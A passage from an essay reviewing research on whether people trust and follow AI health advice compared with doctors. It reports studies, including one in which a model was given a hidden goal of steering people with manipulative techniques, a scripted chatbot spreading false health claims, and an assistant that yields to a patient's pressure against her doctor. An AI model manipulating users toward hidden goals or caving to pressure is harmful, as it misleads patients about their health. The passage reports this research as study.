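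Erickson also considers the worry that a system devoted to the user's best interests would become overbearing and refuse, say, to discuss vapes with an adult who wants one, and replies that a good adviser warns and still informs. Persuasion makes this worry more serious, because a duty of loyalty establishes whose good the adviser must serve but not how far it may go to secure that good. *Beneficent Persuasion* relied on the doctor's fiduciary duty to justify framing risks for the patient's benefit, and a loyal company could defend the same methods on the same grounds. Lange's duty of candour would at least seem to require the company to tell people that its assistant is trying to steer them.

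## Do people respond to health advice from AI as they do to a clinician's?

A company's duty to be open about steering its users matters more if they act on its assistant's advice. Researchers have tested whether people do this in several ways, which can easily give different answers. For example, the woman who refused the blood thinner might say in a survey that she trusts doctors more than AI, rate a chatbot's answer above a doctor's when she doesn't know who wrote each one, and then not follow the advice of either.

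### Whom people say they trust

Most Americans are comfortable with AI contributing to decisions about their health care as long as humans keep oversight, but doctors are less comfortable with it, according to Thompson (2026), *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*.

People still tend to favour a human adviser over an AI one. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people found health advice more credible from nurses than from AI. But the advice itself often mattered more than its source, and people judged it partly by whether it matched what they already expected. This can make mistaken beliefs harder to correct. The woman's brother has taught her to expect bleeding, so she may believe a chatbot that agrees with her over a doctor who doesn't.

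The preference for humans can also reverse when the subject is embarrassing. *Technology-Assisted Interventions in the Delivery of HIV Prevention, Care, and Treatment Services* cites a study by Ntinga and colleagues of rural adults in South Africa who used a chatbot for counselling while testing themselves for HIV. Of them, 79.2% rated it as better than a human counsellor, and they mentioned privacy and the absence of judgement. But the study had no comparison group who saw a counsellor, and people who dislike chatbots probably never tried this one.

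### Advice with the source hidden or mislabelled

Researchers can separate the effect of the source from that of the advice by showing everyone the same text with different labels for who wrote it. Reis and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that people rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they believed that AI had written it or helped a doctor write it.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, also compared advice that AI and doctors had actually written. They took 150 questions patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer them too. Four physicians judged the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. Three groups of about 100 people without medical expertise then each took part in a different experiment.

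The first group tried to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and did no better than chance. The second group rated answers without knowing the source:

| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

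People rated the accurate AI answers as significantly more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers, and they trusted the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors'.

The third group saw randomly assigned labels. People trusted accurate AI answers more with the label "Doctor" than with "AI" or "Doctor assisted by AI". The "Doctor" label did not increase trust in inaccurate answers, and labels had little effect on other ratings, including whether people would follow the advice.

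The doctors in this study had typed quick replies on a forum, some with spelling mistakes, and readers found these harder to understand than GPT-3's answers. People may simply have preferred clearer writing. The study's "inaccurate" answers also included ones that most of the physicians had rated "maybe" accurate. Current models are far stronger than GPT-3 and make fewer mistakes, but a lay reader who couldn't spot GPT-3's errors has little chance of spotting a newer model's rarer and probably subtler ones.

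An AI label therefore seems to make people trust advice somewhat less, but not enough to protect them from bad advice. The label doesn't stop AI from changing minds either. The full title of one preprint, *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, includes the words "despite being perceived as AI".

### A chatty assistant that gets things wrong

The way an assistant talks can also affect whether people believe it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 adults use a health assistant that gave them false information. The Russian newspaper Век describes the set-up in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026). The participants were Americans who thought they were testing a new product called Aida, but its replies followed a fixed script. Some saw a chatty version that greeted them, made small talk, remembered details from earlier and displayed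 its replies letter by letter. Others saw a plain version that made the same false claims.

People trusted the chatty version of Aida more because it weakened their assumption that machines are cold and incapable of judgement, not because it seemed more accurate or objective. They therefore trusted its false claims more for a reason unrelated to whether those claims were true.

Doctors benefit from a pleasant manner too, and Hausman and Welch conceded that a soft smile may persuade where an argument fails. But a doctor's warmth is at least some evidence that she cares about the patient, while an AI assistant's reply appearing one letter at a time is evidence only that a designer chose the effect.

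Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could check the information. One group had no way to check it, one saw a button that did nothing, one had to press a working button, and one could press it or skip it. Checking made people find the information less credible. The button that did nothing made almost no difference to trust, so just seeing that checking is possible doesn't seem to make people more careful. Of the 122 people who could choose whether to check, 61 did. The experiment used only false claims, so it can't show whether people who check true advice come to trust it more.

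### How many people say they followed the advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 British adults for *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Among those who had discussed health, the figure was 73.0%.

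These figures are striking but probably overstate the AI's influence, because 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Some people probably said yes to be agreeable, or counted something they would have done anyway, and nobody checked what they actually did. The gap of 16 percentage points doesn't isolate the AI's influence either, because advice about hobbies is easier to follow than advice about a marriage or an illness.

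Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share of people who said they had followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed it. Yet two to three weeks later, people who had received advice were no better off than people who had chatted about hobbies. The study had no human advisers, so it can't show whether people would have followed a doctor more often.

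### Two trials that tried to change people's intentions

Two randomised trials from the University of Pennsylvania tested whether AI can persuade people who have not had a recommended test or vaccine, and compared it with material that health services already use.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, recruited Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never had bowel cancer screening, or weren't sure whether they had. Before and after the trial, people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to have a stool test or a colonoscopy within a year. On average they started at about 32 for the stool test and 31 for colonoscopy. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups and analysed the answers of 915 people:

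| Group | What people received | Stool-test rating compared with the no-message group |
|---|---|---|
| No message | An unrelated short story | – |
| Expert material | A medical journal's patient summary of official US screening advice | 7.5 points higher |
| One AI message | A text that GPT-4.1 wrote to suit the person's age and gender | 12.9 points higher |
| AI conversation | A chat with GPT-4.1, under instructions to use motivational interviewing | 13.8 points higher |

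For stool tests, the AI conversation and the single AI message both did better than the expert summary. For colonoscopy, the more demanding test, all three did better than no message, but neither AI format did better than the summary. People spent an average of three minutes longer on the conversation than on the single message, with no clear gain, though the trial was too small to show that the two formats work equally well.

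The chatbot also did little motivational interviewing. It mostly asked for concrete details and taught people facts, and only about 1% of its turns invited people to consider another point of view. So the trial is weak evidence about what skilled motivational interviewing could add.

The comparison with the expert summary favours AI in one respect, because the summary set out official recommendations, whereas the AI texts put much more emphasis on motivating people. The single messages relied heavily on social norms, especially duty to one's family and the example of other people, and seldom mentioned cost or insurance. Two clinicians checked 100 of the AI's messages and judged them all accurate and appropriate. But the older women Schoenborn interviewed rejected guilt trips, and some might have seen an appeal to family duty as one.

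The people who received the single message didn't know that an AI had written it, while those in the conversation knew they were talking to one. The conversation worked just as well as the message, which suggests that knowing about the AI didn't put people off much, although the formats differed in other ways. The chatbot also worked better with people who had little trust in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and with people who had never discussed screening with their doctor. These findings were exploratory, but if they hold up, AI may reach some people whom official advice does not.

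The second trial was less favourable to AI. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada to four groups. Their children were old enough for the HPV vaccine but had not had it, as far as the parents knew. On average, the parents rated the chance that their child would have it within a year at 27 out of 100.

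One group received no message. Another spent at least three minutes reading their own country's official information about the vaccine. The other two groups talked for at least three minutes to GPT-4o, which had instructions to encourage vaccination and knew each parent's main reason for holding back. One version answered in its usual style, with paragraphs and bullet points, and the other in no more than three conversational sentences at a time. The table shows how much higher each group's intention was than that of parents who received no message. The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely parents' answers varied:

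| | Straight afterwards | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official text | 0.53 | Higher | 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Chatbot, short replies | 0.33 | Higher | No clear difference |

The official text did at least as well as the chatbots at first, and only the text had a lasting effect. Parents spent about 70 seconds longer with the usual-style chatbot than with the text and found it more empathetic, but it was no more persuasive. No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who received no message.

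About 19% of parents assigned to a chatbot gave no answer straight afterwards, compared with 13% of the text group and 10% of the no-message group. Parents who dropped out were slightly more hesitant about vaccines to begin with, so the chatbots may have lost some of those who most needed persuading.

AI may have done better in the screening trial partly because it was compared with a text that was harder to read. The screening summary needed the reading level of a 16-year-old, while the official vaccine texts suited readers of roughly 11 to 14. In an earlier American trial, a chatbot based on GPT-4 did raise parents' intention more than a CDC brochure, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure. AI may have little advantage over a clear leaflet if people read it.

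### When researchers counted vaccinations

Neither of these trials showed that AI led anyone to have a test or a vaccine. The screening trial ended as soon as people had rated their intentions. In the HPV trial, only 82 parents across all four groups said that their child had been vaccinated within 45 days, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a Chinese trial that did measure action. It included 2,671 parents of unvaccinated girls, mostly aged 12 to 15, in Shanghai and Anhui Province. The researchers randomly assigned whole school classes, so that parents in half of the classes could use a chatbot for two weeks and the others received only the usual local promotion. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 but drew its answers from a database that public health experts had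 checked.

| After two weeks | Chatbot | Usual promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated or booked | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Parent had consulted a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Parent willing to have daughter vaccinated | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Average score on ten questions about HPV | 7.1 | 6.2 |

Parents in the chatbot group were nearly four times as likely to act as those in the other group, although their willingness changed no more. Most of these parents were willing before the trial began but had not acted. The chatbot may have helped them by answering practical questions about cost, eligibility and appointments, or by leading them to a professional who persuaded them. Either would be easier to defend than overcoming a refusal, because it helps parents do what they already want to do.

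Even with the chatbot, only about one in ten willing parents had booked or obtained a vaccination after two weeks. Parents had to pay for it themselves, and the version most of them wanted was in short supply. Of the 92 girls counted as successes in the chatbot group, 17 had received the vaccine and 75 had appointments that the researchers knew about only from the parents. The researchers also sent parents a link every four days. Those reminders may account for part of the effect, and text messages could have delivered them without a chatbot.

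The Chinese and Pennsylvanian results are compatible. Hou and colleagues compared their chatbot with ordinary promotion, while Sehgal and colleagues compared theirs with a text that parents had to read. A chatbot can work much better than ordinary promotion without working better than a good leaflet.

Google DeepMind researchers measured behaviour differently in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro model a hidden goal of moving people towards one option, and sometimes also instructed it to use manipulative techniques. A control group read cards slanted the same way. Afterwards, people could commit to an action in principle and put money behind it.

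The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics and countries, so evidence that AI can sway voters may be a poor guide to its effect on patients. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how much it influenced people. A company that checks its health assistant only by counting manipulative phrases could therefore miss the conversations that had the most effect.

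### AI compared with human counsellors

Few trials have compared AI directly with a person doing the same job, and in most of these the person was not a clinician. *Chatbot-Delivered Real-Time Support to Improve HIV Self-Testing Rates* reports that, among 531 men in Hong Kong who have sex with men, offering home tests with counselling from a chatbot was no worse, within a margin set in advance, than offering them with counselling from a human administrator. According to Sehgal and colleagues, the chatbot was a simpler system than a language model and was built into a testing service.

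A larger claim for AI comes from a year-long trial by Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025), which *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* summarises. It included 368 overweight or obese American adults at risk of diabetes. Half received a referral to an app that sent personalised advice and reminders, and half to a remote programme with trained lifestyle coaches. Further figures come from *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*:

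| | AI programme | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed it | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Lost at least 5% of body weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Met the trial's overall goal for weight, activity or blood sugar | 31.7% | 31.9% |

The two programmes produced nearly the same result, although the true figure for the AI programme could be up to about eight points lower. More people started and finished the AI programme, probably because it fitted more easily into their week. Since this did not lead to better health, the human coaches may have helped the people who stayed with them somewhat more.

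A much smaller trial in the same review included 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start insulin or adjust their dose. Those who used a conversational AI reached the right dose in about 15 days, while those whose clinicians adjusted it in the usual way took more than 56. The AI group also kept to their treatment better. Frequent contact probably explains much of the difference, since an AI system can ask about blood sugar every day and a clinic can't.

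All of these people had agreed to take part in a programme or needed help with a treatment. None had turned down a doctor's advice and then had an AI or a second doctor try to change their minds. No published trial appears to have compared the two in that situation, so nobody yet knows whether her doctor or an AI assistant would be more likely to persuade the woman who refused the blood thinner.

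### What AI does to trust in doctors

An AI assistant can also affect how much a patient trusts her doctor. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment in which 135 American adults had an online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex". Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

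When CareBot agreed with a doctor's recommendation, people found the recommendation more credible. When it disagreed, they saw the medical question as less certain and the doctor as lazier. The increase in uncertainty was especially large among people who believe that machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

Dr. Alex was itself a chatbot, because human doctors could not have given every participant the same consultation. The effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex human-like. A patient who has known her doctor for years may be much harder to unsettle. The study also measured impressions of the doctor, not whether anyone started therapy.

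If the woman who refused the blood thinner believes machines are objective and presses an assistant until it agrees with her, she may trust her doctor less, even though the assistant disagrees with the doctor only because she pressed it.

Cheng Chen, who led the experiment, suggests that a doctor could mention an AI's disagreement indirectly, for instance by saying that one of the tools has highlighted some points worth exploring together. This might keep the patient's trust, but it hides that the tool reached a different conclusion, which the patient might well want to know. A co-author, S. Shyam Sundar, makes the better suggestion that the doctor point out the disagreement and explain possible reasons for it, such as the AI having been trained mostly on data from white Western patients.

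Doctors who are open about using AI may lose some trust even when the AI agrees with them. In the label experiments by Reis and by Shekar and colleagues, people trusted advice less when they thought a doctor had produced it with AI than when they thought the doctor had worked alone. The American College of Physicians still wants doctors to lean towards telling patients when they use AI. A doctor who keeps quiet to preserve a patient's trust is relying on trust the patient might not give if they knew.
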